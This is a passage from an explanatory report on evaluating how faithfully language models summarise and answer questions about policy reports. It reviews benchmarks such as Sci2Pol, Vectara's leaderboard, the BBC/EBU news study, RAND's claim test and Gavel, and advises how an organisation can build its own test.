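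| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

These are still high error rates for models that had just given a correct definition. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. This comparison is the weak point of their argument, because they support it with examples and didn't measure how often people make such mistakes. Many students can define a Nash equilibrium, a situation in game theory where no player gains by being the only one to change strategy, and then fail to find one in an exam.

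A correct definition may also be too easy a keystone, because a model could have memorised it. The researchers checked this by also requiring some correct classifications, and found that models that passed were only modestly better at using the concept afterwards. But their standard was strict. A model had to get ten further questions right, and one with a 95% chance on each would do so only about 60% of the time.

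They also looked for contradictions by having a model write an example of a concept and later judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, did so in fewer than 2%.

Another experiment started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions, answered each one, and then graded its own answers along with some deliberately wrong ones. On average, about 31% of the grades were wrong. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model approves its own mistake. However, some of the grading errors may come from poor proofreading, since the deliberately wrong answers were only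 slightly wrong.

All of these models are at least a year and a half old, so the rates can't be applied to the models of December 2026. The method is still usable and doesn't require a benchmark. Before relying on a model's account of the holiday-let regulation, the official could invent a few hosts like Asha, work out by hand which have to pay, and see whether the model reaches the same answers.

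## How summaries misstate a source and how the errors are counted

Unlike the question about Asha's fee, a request for a summary requires the model to decide which of a report's several hundred statements matter. An official who reads only the summary can't tell if it has left out a condition.

### Six errors in summarising one sentence

Suppose a policy report contains this sentence: "In a pilot, free bus passes raised job applications from under-25s in two of five towns, and the review panel recommends extending the scheme if funding allows." A model could misstate it in at least six ways.

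| Error | Faulty summary | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The pilot cost £4 million. | The sentence gives no cost |
| Contradiction | The panel recommends ending the scheme. | The panel recommends the opposite |
| Lost qualifier | The panel recommends extending the scheme. | The recommendation depends on funding |
| Overgeneralisation | Free bus passes help young people find work. | The pilot found more applications, in two towns out of five |
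| Wrong attribution | The government recommends extending the scheme if funding allows. | The recommendation comes from the panel |
| Omission | Free bus passes raised job applications from under-25s in two of five towns. | The recommendation is missing |

The £4 million could be the true cost, reproduced from a news story in the model's training data. It is still unfaithful to the source, and an official who cites the report for that figure will be citing something the report doesn't contain. A faithful summary can also be false if it repeats a mistake in the report.

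The types of error overlap. A summary that drops "if funding allows" omits three words but also turns a conditional recommendation into a firm one. One researcher might count this as an omission and another as a distortion, so error totals from different studies are hard to compare.

### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic measures compare a model's summary with a reference summary that a person wrote. ROUGE counts the words or phrases the two have in common. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words.

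Suppose the reference is "The panel recommends extending the scheme if funding allows." A summary that replaces "extending" with "ending" reverses the recommendation but still matches eight of the nine words, so it scores 0.89. "Reviewers want it to continue, provided there is money" keeps the meaning but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) found similar failures with policy briefs, short articles that explain a scientific paper to policymakers. They collected 85 papers, each with a brief by the same authors. ROUGE scores fell sharply after small grammatical changes that kept the meaning. BERTScore, a newer measure that compares words by meaning, stayed high even when key sections of a brief were missing. An official who relied on BERTScore could therefore approve a summary that lacks its section on policy implications.

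### Checking claim by claim

A more precise method splits the summary into separate claims and checks each against the source. If a summary makes eight claims and the source supports seven, its precision is 7/8, or 87.5%. If someone who knows the source has listed its ten key points and the summary includes five, its coverage is 5/10, or 50%.

Faithfulness scores usually measure something like precision, which a model can raise by writing less. A summary with one safe claim has 100% precision but at most 10% coverage. Both measures also weight every item equally, so a wrong deadline counts no more than a wrong page number.

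Splitting sentences into claims also needs care. If a program divides "The panel recommends extending the scheme if funding allows" into one claim about the recommendation and another about funding, the recommendation loses its condition. A checker might then pass "The panel recommends extending the scheme", which is the lost-qualifier error in the table.

Many summaries can contain an error even when precision is high. If each claim has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that a summary of 20 claims has no errors is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. To raise that chance to 95%, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being right.

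Errors are probably not independent. A model that misreads one definition may get several claims wrong in the same summary, which leaves more of its other summaries free of errors. In the extreme case, 3% of summaries would be wrong throughout and 97% would be perfect. If no summary had more than one error, only 40% would be free of errors. The official therefore can't tell from a rate per claim how many summaries are safe to use.

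Developers usually have another model check the summaries, and it also makes mistakes. Wu, Furnas and colleagues tested 13 models on deciding whether a source supported a claim, and the best averaged about 86%. Suppose a checker is right 86% of the time about both true and false claims, and 30 of 1,000 claims are wrong. It will catch about 26 of the 30 but also flag about 136 correct claims, so about five out of six warnings will be false alarms. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer checkers should do better. But as summaries become more accurate, false alarms make up a larger share of the warnings.

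### Finding what is missing

Checking the claims in a summary can't reveal an omission, because the missing fact leaves no claim to check. To find omissions, a checker can write questions from the source and try to answer them from the summary. For example, "In how many of the five towns did applications rise?" can be answered from the report but not from the summary "Free bus passes help young people find work." The checker can also catch inventions and contradictions by writing questions from the summary and trying to answer them from the source.

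The result depends on the questions. A program that writes them may produce one about the name of a town but none about whether the recommendation has a condition. The model that answers them may also fill a gap in the summary with information from its training data, which would hide the omission.

*OmitEHR* (2026), a method for checking summaries of hospital records, scores each sentence in a record separately for salience and coverage. Salience is the probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content in the summary, which a program learns to estimate from past summaries that clinicians wrote. Coverage ranges from 0, if the content is absent from the new summary, to 2, if it is stated directly. A sentence with high salience and a coverage score of 0 is a likely omission. Hospitals can choose how many likely omissions to review. A longer list catches more omissions but takes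 more of clinicians' time.

A ministry would find this harder to copy because it may not have many expert summaries of similar papers. A program trained on past summaries would also learn their writers' habits. If those writers routinely left out the costs to councils, the program would treat those costs as unimportant.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried to detect omissions by changing the source. Changing a fact in the source should weaken the match between source and summary much more if the summary covers that fact than if it omits it. They tested this on 80 matched pairs, in which a summary either covered a fact or left it out.

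Rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affected the match. After a correction for this, the method could tell a covered fact from an omitted one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Automatic detection of omissions was therefore still weak in November 2026, at least with the four open models tested.

A fact's position in the source may affect whether the summary includes it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries resembled the beginning of a source slightly more than its middle or end. Average similarity ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.820 to 0.840 for the end, depending on the model and the texts. The difference is small, and it may be partly justified because writers often put their main points first. Checking whether a summary of a long paper includes the conditions that appear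 late in it would still be sensible.

### Models and experts as judges

Many researchers now ask a model to rate summaries against a list of criteria. In *Sci2Pol*, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each policy brief on four criteria: whether it captured the paper's findings, methods and context; whether every claim could be traced to the paper; whether it was readable; and whether its implications were specific enough to act on. These criteria cover much that ROUGE misses, but the scores depend on Gemini's reading of the paper.

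Model judges also have biases. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) says the view that models have largely solved summarisation rests on findings that people and model judges often prefer models' summaries to human ones, and that models' summaries contain fewer invented details. The paper warns that model judges may favour a summary because of its position in a pair or because it resembles their own writing. Testers can address the position bias by showing each pair in both orders. The bias towards similar writing is harder to remove, and it would tend to favour machine-written summaries over human ones.

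*Sci2Pol* allows a rough comparison between academic knowledge and summarising. Its "understanding" score combines 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro with a task in which models sort sentences by their role in a policy brief. Its "summarisation" score is the judge's rating of summaries of selected paragraphs, and its "generation" score is the judge's rating of policy briefs, or sections of them, written from the full paper.

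| Model | Understanding | Summarisation | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 87.2 | 77.0 | 84.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83.8 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| Grok 3 | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.1 | 82.7 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 74.6 | 84.8 |

Across all 13 models, the rank correlation is 0.49 between understanding and summarisation, and 0.35 between understanding and generation. With so few models, the true correlations could be close to zero or quite strong. The judge may also have affected the rankings, because Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, and Gemma 3 27B came twelfth on understanding but third on generation.

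A training experiment gives clearer evidence that the scores can change independently. Wu, Furnas and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 639 pairs of source documents and policy briefs. The model's summarisation score rose from 64.4 to 78.3, while its understanding score fell from 47.7 to 44.3. The training may have taught the model to select better points, or only to write in a style that the judge rates more highly. In either case, an official who looked only at the understanding score would have missed the change in the summaries.

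Expert readers can judge importance better than any of these automatic measures, but they are slow and expensive, and they need to agree on what a good summary is. Climate Policy Radar, a non-profit with a database of more than 30,000 documents, had its policy experts label summaries as good or bad. Its *Future sparks* explains that the team quickly learned that what counted as good depended on the type of document and its audience. The team then adjusted a model's instructions until its labels reliably matched the experts', and used the same criteria to generate new summaries.

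The experts eventually labelled the vast majority of the new summaries useful. But the database's users mainly want to know whether a document is worth opening, which takes less detail than deciding whether to act on it. The team had not yet worked out how to check that the summaries were faithful, so the label did not show that they were accurate.

### Overgeneralised summaries of scientific papers

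The most detailed evidence on one type of error, overgeneralization, comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and several versions of Claude. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

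Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. A generic is a claim about a whole category that gives no quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense claim presents what happened in one sample as something that holds now. An action-guiding claim turns a finding into a recommendation. They assessed only whether the conclusions went beyond the source, not whether the conclusions were true.

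One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary of the abstract, Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary left out the doses and the length of the trial, and added a claim about safety that the abstract's conclusion did not make.

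The researchers tried three prompts. One asked only for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
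| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Subtracting the 20 abstracts that already had a broad conclusion gives the paper's headline range of 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries less accurate, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. A simpler possibility is that the instruction led to longer summaries, which have more sentences where a broad claim could appear; the analysis did not adjust for length.

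Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Most people who use a chat website can't change this setting.

For the 100 full articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a medical digest. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of containing broad generalisations were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. The paper describes this as nearly five times more likely, which treats odds as probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' did, a little over twice as many. That gap is still large, though it might be smaller if the models were compared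 with university press offices, which have more reason than medical experts to exaggerate.

The rates also count mild and serious changes equally. By the paper's definition, every generic is in the present tense. For the four older models, the total number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from the past to the present tense, under every prompt. Changing "bariatric surgery was associated with" to "is associated with" therefore counts as much as calling dulaglutide safe. The study gives good evidence that many models broadened conclusions, but it doesn't show how often a doctor or an official would have made a worse decision as a result.

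Most of the newer models in the study overgeneralised more than the older ones, so better general ability did not automatically fix the problem. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, more highly than laypeople or experts did. This might help explain the overgeneralising, since a model that rates sweeping claims as more credible may be more likely to write them.

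### Assistants' answers about the news

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, studied a related task. The assistants had to find their own sources to answer questions such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", rather than summarise a document they were given. An error could therefore come from a poor search as well as from poor reading.

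In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and opinions added by the assistant. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and some problem in 81%.

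| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The broadcasters' press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives a headline figure of 45%. "Misrepresent" is too strong a word for that figure, because an accurate answer could still count towards it if it gave no sources. Gemini also raised the average, and the other three assistants averaged about 34%. A smaller share of answers, 20%, had significant accuracy problems. That figure is closer to what the official wants to know, although it still includes mistakes from relying on outdated pages.

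Some of the errors match those in the bus-pass example. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini used a satirical radio segment as a factual source, added words to a quotation from it, and linked to a video from a different publisher. Assistants did much better on simple facts. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

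The BBC had run an earlier round on its own. The share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the later one, though the method changed somewhat. The assistants have had well over a year of updates since June 2025, so these percentages are no longer a good estimate of their current error rates.

### Faithfulness leaderboards

Faithfulness leaderboards come closer to the official's task because they give the model a text. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported statements, published a new version of its leaderboard in late 2025. Models must summarise more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, using only what is in the text. Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 is counted as containing a hallucination, meaning something the article doesn't support.

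Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then new and among the strongest models at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but in late 2025, someone who picked the model with the best results on academic tests could have ended up with one that did worse on this measure.

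Stronger models weren't necessarily worse readers, because the rate counts summaries with an error, not individual false claims, and a model that writes more has more chances to make one. If two models are equally reliable on each claim, but one makes four times as many claims per summary, an error rate of 3.3% for the shorter summaries implies about 12.6% for the longer ones, assuming independent errors. The prompt also forbids inference, so the detector might flag a reasonable conclusion, such as "three towns saw no rise" added to a summary of the bus-pass sentence.

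Vectara found that rates were generally higher for longer and more complex articles. The longest article, at about 32,000 tokens, was shorter than the official's ninety-page paper. Vectara excludes refusals from the rate and reports them separately, so readers can see if a model improved its position by declining difficult articles. The leaderboard doesn't measure omissions, so a model can still improve its position by leaving difficult points out of its summaries.

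Other leaderboards combine faithfulness with different abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages four tests: answering from memory, answering with a search engine, answering questions about images, and grounding, which means keeping to a supplied document. A model that scores 90% on the first three and 50% on grounding averages 80%, the same as one that scores 80% on all four. The official would need to look up the grounding score separately.

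## Tests of language models on policy reports

Policy reports contain material that news articles often lack, such as conditional recommendations, forecasts, and disagreements between the organizations they quote. A few research institutes have tested models on such reports, mostly with small samples.

### RAND's test of claims about reports

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark they built at RAND, a non-profit policy research institute. They accept that MMLU and BIG-Bench, the larger collection from which BIG-Bench Hard comes, provide useful information about factual recall and general reasoning, but argue that neither fully captures how a model performs on real policy tasks.

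In the RAND test, a system judges how faithful a claim is to a published research report. An invented excerpt shows why "true" and "false" are not enough: "Grants raised heat-pump installations by 18% in the three pilot counties. The energy department expects the same effect nationwide. The audit office does not."

| Claim | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The pilot cost £40 million. | Unsupported: the excerpt gives no cost |
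| Grants raised installations by 18% in four counties. | Partly inaccurate: there were three counties |
| The pilot did not cover the whole country. | Inferred: the excerpt implies this without stating it |
| Grants would have the same effect nationwide. | Disputed: the department and the audit office disagree |

Abdurahaman and colleagues used six categories of truthfulness and report that this finer scale revealed differences in how systems handled unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions.

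The team also tried to generate the claims automatically, but found it hard to get good complex ones from the software. People had to refine or correct much of its output. An organisation that wants a similar test should therefore expect to spend staff time writing it.

The tested systems chose the right category for 48% to 54% of the claims. Abdurahaman and colleagues conclude that these baseline set-ups might need to be modified and tested further before anyone relies on them for high-stakes policy work.

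### How bad a score of about 50% is

A system that guessed evenly among six labels would be right about 17% of the time. The RAND systems did far better, but their usefulness depends on which labels they confused. A system that wrongly labels a partly inaccurate claim as unsupported still warns the reader, while one that labels it as accurate lets the error through. If the official only needs to know whether to rely on a claim, the best system's accuracy could be 54% or higher.

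The gap between the lowest and highest scores, 48% and 54%, may also be due to chance. If the scores are independent, the gap exceeds its margin of error only if the test has at least about 530 claims. If the systems tend to fail on the same claims, with a correlation of 0.5, about 270 are enough.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a similar result. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models did poorly, even with reasoning and web search, though giving them selected evidence helped. The scale probably accounts for part of the difficulty, since two careful people could agree that a claim is wrong but disagree about whether it is "False" or "Pants on Fire".

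In RAND's test, systems had to judge claims but not write summaries. A system could label every claim about the heat-pump excerpt correctly and still write a summary that leaves out the audit office's doubts.

The result is more relevant to checking a finished summary, because the official could give a second model the report and one sentence of the summary at a time. Systems like those in the RAND test would be too unreliable to do this alone. The strongest models of December 2026 may do better, and Abdurahaman and colleagues recommend trying newer reasoning models.

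### Policy questions without the policy

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyBench, a much larger benchmark with nearly 21,000 questions on US and Chinese policies. It seems to test mostly what models remember, although its description includes the phrase "policy comprehension". Memorisation questions cover dates, provisions, terms and organisations. Understanding questions cover a policy's ideas, the interests behind it and the institutions involved. Application questions include calculations and decisions in particular scenarios.

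The table shows the scores of five of the 11 models, in per cent, averaged over the two countries.

| Model | Memorisation | Understanding | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 | 64 | 74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57 | 64 | 71 |
| o4-mini | 50 | 60 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 60 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 59 | 70 |

Bao and colleagues attribute the low memorisation scores to models' unreliable recall of facts from training. That explanation only makes sense if the models answered without being given the policies. If so, PolicyBench is closer to MMLU than to RAND's test. More than a third of its questions are about articles and dates.

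The higher application scores may partly result from how the answers are marked. The first two levels contain only multiple-choice and true/false questions. The third adds open-ended questions, and two language models mark each answer from 0 to 5, so a partly correct answer earns some credit. Each open-ended answer also counts for up to five times as much as a multiple-choice one. The four models that took turns marking were all being tested themselves.

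Twelve university students without policy expertise also tried 100 questions each, with and without the policy texts. The texts helped a great deal with memorisation questions but hardly at all with understanding questions. Bao and colleagues interpret the small difference on understanding questions as a sign that these questions depend on reasoning. But if reading the policy barely helps people answer a question, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has read the policy well, even when the tester supplies the text.

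A training experiment raises another doubt. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, with no policy appearing in both sets. Its accuracy on US memorisation questions rose from 23.4% to 35.4%. The model can't have learned many of those facts from questions about other policies. More likely, it learned what correct options tend to look like, as another small model did when Chandak and colleagues trained it on answer options without the questions. Language models wrote PolicyBench's wrong options, which increases the chance of such patterns.

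PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, tests how accurately models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 US households. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol led with 95.0% of answers exactly right, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 93.7%. Current models are evidently good at applying detailed policy rules to individual households, but a model that calculates a tax credit correctly may still misreport a study of whether the credit works.

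### Extracting evidence from policy evaluations

The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) has used a language model on a task closer to the official's. Its AI Reader reads evaluations and audits of government policies and extracts evidence on questions such as how effective a policy was and how well the authorities implemented it.

Kappe and Dzebo (2025), in *Can AI produce reliable and consistent data analysis?*, tested the tool on four documents that they had also analysed by hand. They ran it about ten times on each document and scored its answers against their own, finding an average agreement of about 85%. The tool and the researchers also tended to agree on which questions a document left unanswered. Kappe and Dzebo noticed no invented facts, which they think was likely because their prompts required page references and direct quotations.

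The 85% is probably too high for a new document, because Kappe and Dzebo improved the prompts by testing them on the same four documents. Their first, broad questions produced generic and repetitive answers, or none at all. They rewrote the questions and added definitions and instructions until the answers fitted their framework.

The researchers' own analysis is also an imperfect standard, because they sometimes disagreed about the correct answer and the tool found some points they had missed. The tool's answers varied between runs, with consistency ranging from 69% to 90% across the four documents. Often three or four runs gave similar results and one differed for no clear reason. Kappe and Dzebo suggest running every document twice, which would expose some of the unstable answers, although both runs can contain the same mistake.

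By August 2026 the project had produced 81,758 summaries from 2,164 documents, of which 1,533 were audits and 631 were evaluations (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026, *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*). Each document had about 38 summaries on average, each covering one aspect of a policy. Dzebo and Kappe cite the earlier 85% as evidence that the extraction works, but that figure still comes from four documents. Better text cleaning had also raised the average number of summaries per document from 21 to 35. If the pilot ran without this cleaning, its result describes an earlier version of the system.

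The brief's new accuracy figures measure a different step, in which a classifier reads each extracted summary and assigns it a category, such as "effective" or "partially effective". Dzebo and Kappe compared the classifier's choices with researchers' labels on 67 to 102 summaries for each of nine variables. In the text, they report a mean accuracy of 90% and a range from 81.1% to 100%, but the nine figures in their results table range from 78.6% to 90.1% and average 84.8%. The table is the better source because it includes sample sizes and confidence intervals.

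Neither average shows whether the summaries match the documents. Suppose an evaluation found that a scheme worked in two of five towns, and the AI Reader summarized this as "the scheme worked". The classifier could correctly label that summary "effective", but the database would still be wrong. If extraction and classification were each right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right only about 72% of the time.

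Dzebo and Kappe also note that generic text-comparison models treat, for example, "achieved 40% of the target" and "achieved 90% of the target" as nearly identical. The SEI team trained its models on pairs of evaluation summaries to better distinguish such phrases. An organisation that uses similar software to compare a summary with its source should check whether it detects a changed number.

### A language model as the examiner

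An early test on a US defence bill shows how much can go wrong in marking a model's answers. In *Talk to the NDAA*, Garrison, Fisher and Berge (2024) describe a RAG system they built for the Senate draft of the 2024 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets US defence policy. They did the work for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs three federally funded research centres.

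GPT-4 and Mistral-7b, a small open model, answered eight questions under 24 combinations of settings. The settings changed the size of the passages that the search returned and how many the model received. GPT-4 then marked every answer, including its own, as a pass or fail for faithfulness and relevancy. An answer was faithful if the retrieved passages supported it, and relevant if it answered the question.

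Mistral passed the faithfulness test 89% of the time and GPT-4 77%. GPT-4 passed the relevancy test 73% of the time and Mistral 45%. Using smaller passages helped a little, but the choice of model and the question mattered more.

Two of the printed answers make the faithfulness scores hard to trust. When asked about studies on recruiting and retention, Mistral merged a report on military graduates who leave to play professional sport with an evaluation of a programme for foreign students. Its answer described a non-existent programme for foreign students who play professional sport, but still passed on faithfulness. When asked which recruiting study was the highest priority for a federally funded research centre, GPT-4 replied that the text did not rank the studies, and this answer failed on both criteria.

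Garrison and colleagues think GPT-4's reply probably failed because it named no study, although the retrieved passages contained possible examples. But they acknowledge that the bill doesn't specify the highest priority. An official would want to know that, so the reply was arguably the best one available.

Both models had trouble with questions about subjects missing from the bill. The bill mentions amphibious warships but not amphibious vehicles, and GPT-4 failed on faithfulness in 58% of its answers about such vehicles. Its failure rate on relevancy was also 58% when asked about artificial intelligence in the Coast Guard, another missing subject. Some of these failures could again be correct refusals that the marker didn't recognise.

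The percentages are only of historical interest now, because both models are long out of date. They also come from only eight questions, which the researchers repeated. But many organisations still use one model to mark another's answers, and they could read some of the marked answers themselves, as Garrison and colleagues did.

### Laws, regulations and court cases

Answer keys written by people also have gaps. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) introduced LaborBench, a set of questions based on an annual comparison of US states' unemployment insurance laws that takes legal experts almost six months to update. One question is whether a state lets people have income tax withheld from their unemployment benefits. To answer it, a system may have to search a legal code as large as California's, which has nearly 160,000 sections.

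In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), the system STARA scored 83% on LaborBench, ahead of the commercial tools Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI. The researchers then checked STARA's apparent false positives, which were provisions it had reported that weren't in the answer key, a comparison compiled by experts. Many of these provisions were in the state codes, and counting them as correct raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, so more than half of its apparent errors were faults in the answer key.

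This kind of correction can only raise a score. If STARA and the experts both overlooked a provision, the answer counted as correct and nobody had a reason to check it. The 92% is also hard to compare fairly with the other tools' scores unless someone rechecks their apparent errors too.

*RegExtract* (October 2026) tests how well models extract information from regulations on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. It contains 976 annotations from 20 documents. The researchers found "substantial room for improvement" in both the values that models extracted and the passages they cited as support. A wrong passage reference makes even a correct value harder for the official to check.

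*Gavel* (2026) is closer to the official's task because its models had to summarise long legal cases. The researchers used a checklist for each case to score the summaries for precision and coverage (which they call recall). The table compares the scores for the shortest and longest cases, in per cent.

| Model | Coverage, shortest | Coverage, longest | Precision, shortest | Precision, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
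| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.6 | 47.9 | 63.4 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 59.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 60.9 | 62.0 |

As the cases got longer, the four models, all from 2025, left more out of their summaries, but what they included did not become less accurate. An official who checked only the sentences in a summary would have missed the decline in coverage. Coverage may have declined partly because the summaries grew much less than the cases did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 405 words for the shortest cases and 560 for the longest. Asking for a longer summary might recover some of the missing points.

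*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested more recent models, one flagship from each of six companies, on questions with the evidence either easy to find or buried. When the evidence was buried, Claude Fable 5's score fell from 89.4% to 77.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85.2% to 67.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 82.9% to 78.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol tied for last when the evidence was easy to find but came second when it was buried, so the models' ranking on easy material poorly predicted their ranking on hard material.

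That order is uncertain. The percentages fit a test with about 123 clean questions and 77 buried ones. With 77 questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of almost ten points either way. If those counts are right, the two sets also contained different questions, so some of the drop could have occurred because the buried questions were harder, not because they were buried. Even so, the answers of a model that gets a quarter of such questions wrong need checking when a decision depends on a detail deep in a report.

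### Testing a model on one's own documents

An organisation can run a small version of RAND's test on its own reports. Salaudeen and colleagues advise first writing down the claim to be tested, such as "This assistant can tell which statements in a draft briefing are supported by our reports."

The test reports should match those staff use, including their annexes, tables and awkward scans. Unpublished reports, or ones that came out after the model's training, are best because the model can't have memorised them. The organisation should use a few reports only to improve the prompt and leave them out of the final score, which would avoid the main weakness of SEI's pilot.

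Another approach is to generate documents from a set of known facts, as Roig (2026) does in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. The answer key is then exact, and a tester can produce a new set of documents if the old one leaks. Generated documents may be tidier than real ones, though, so they work better as a supplement to real documents than as a replacement.

Staff then write about ten claims for each report. Some should be plainly true, some plainly false, and others unsupported, partly inaccurate, inferred or disputed, as in the heat-pump example. Several should depend on a condition, a footnote or a table late in the report. The categories should be roughly equal, so that a model can't score well by accepting everything. The results should show which categories the model confused, since accepting a false claim usually does more damage than questioning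 a true one.

In a passage-free control, the tester gives the model the same claims without the report and asks for its best guess. If the model gets 84% right with the report and 58% without it, then it got at least 26% of the claims right only when it had the report. If it gets 81% right without the report, the test needs harder or less familiar claims. The tester can also change a deadline from June to September in a copy of the report. If the model is given that copy and still accepts the June date, it is not relying on the copy.

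Two people who know the subject should label every claim separately before they see the model's answers. Their rate of agreement helps put the model's score in context. If they agree on only 80% of the claims, a model that matches one of them 78% of the time does about as well as the other expert. They should discuss their disagreements and report separately on any claims they can't settle. They should recheck a sample of the answers that match the key as well as those that don't, so that corrections can either lower or raise the score.

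The test should use the same product and settings as everyday work. On PolicyEngine's leaderboard, three Claude models ran without extended reasoning because of how the test collected their answers. A ministry could make the opposite mistake by testing a model with reasoning on and then giving staff a cheaper version with it off. Running the test twice will show how much the answers vary between runs.

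Anyone who wants summaries should also have the two experts list the points that a summary must include and count how many survive.

The number of claims required depends on the precision the organisation needs. For an expected accuracy p and a margin of error d, the standard formula is n = (1.96/d)² × p(1 − p). If a model is right about 85% of the time, a margin of five points requires 196 claims. The formula assumes that claims are independent, but claims about the same report are correlated. With m claims per report and a correlation of ρ between them, n claims provide only as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1.

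| 200 claims spread over | Equivalent independent claims | Margin at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 reports, 1 claim each | 200 | ±4.9 points |
| 20 reports, 10 claims each | 105 | ±6.8 points |
| 5 reports, 40 claims each | 41 | ±11.0 points |

More reports with fewer claims each give a better estimate, but the experts need longer to read them. Twenty reports with ten claims each is a reasonable compromise for a first test.

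Rare but serious errors may not appear in a small test. If a model makes no mistakes on n independent claims, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A model that correctly handles 60 claims about funding conditions might therefore get one in twenty such claims wrong.

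## Trials of AI summaries in government

RAND and the Stockholm Environment Institute tested models on finished reports, while government bodies have tried them on everyday paperwork, such as asylum interviews and letters about planning. These trials can measure whether a summary still saves time once staff have checked it, which benchmarks do not measure.

### Five submissions to an Australian inquiry

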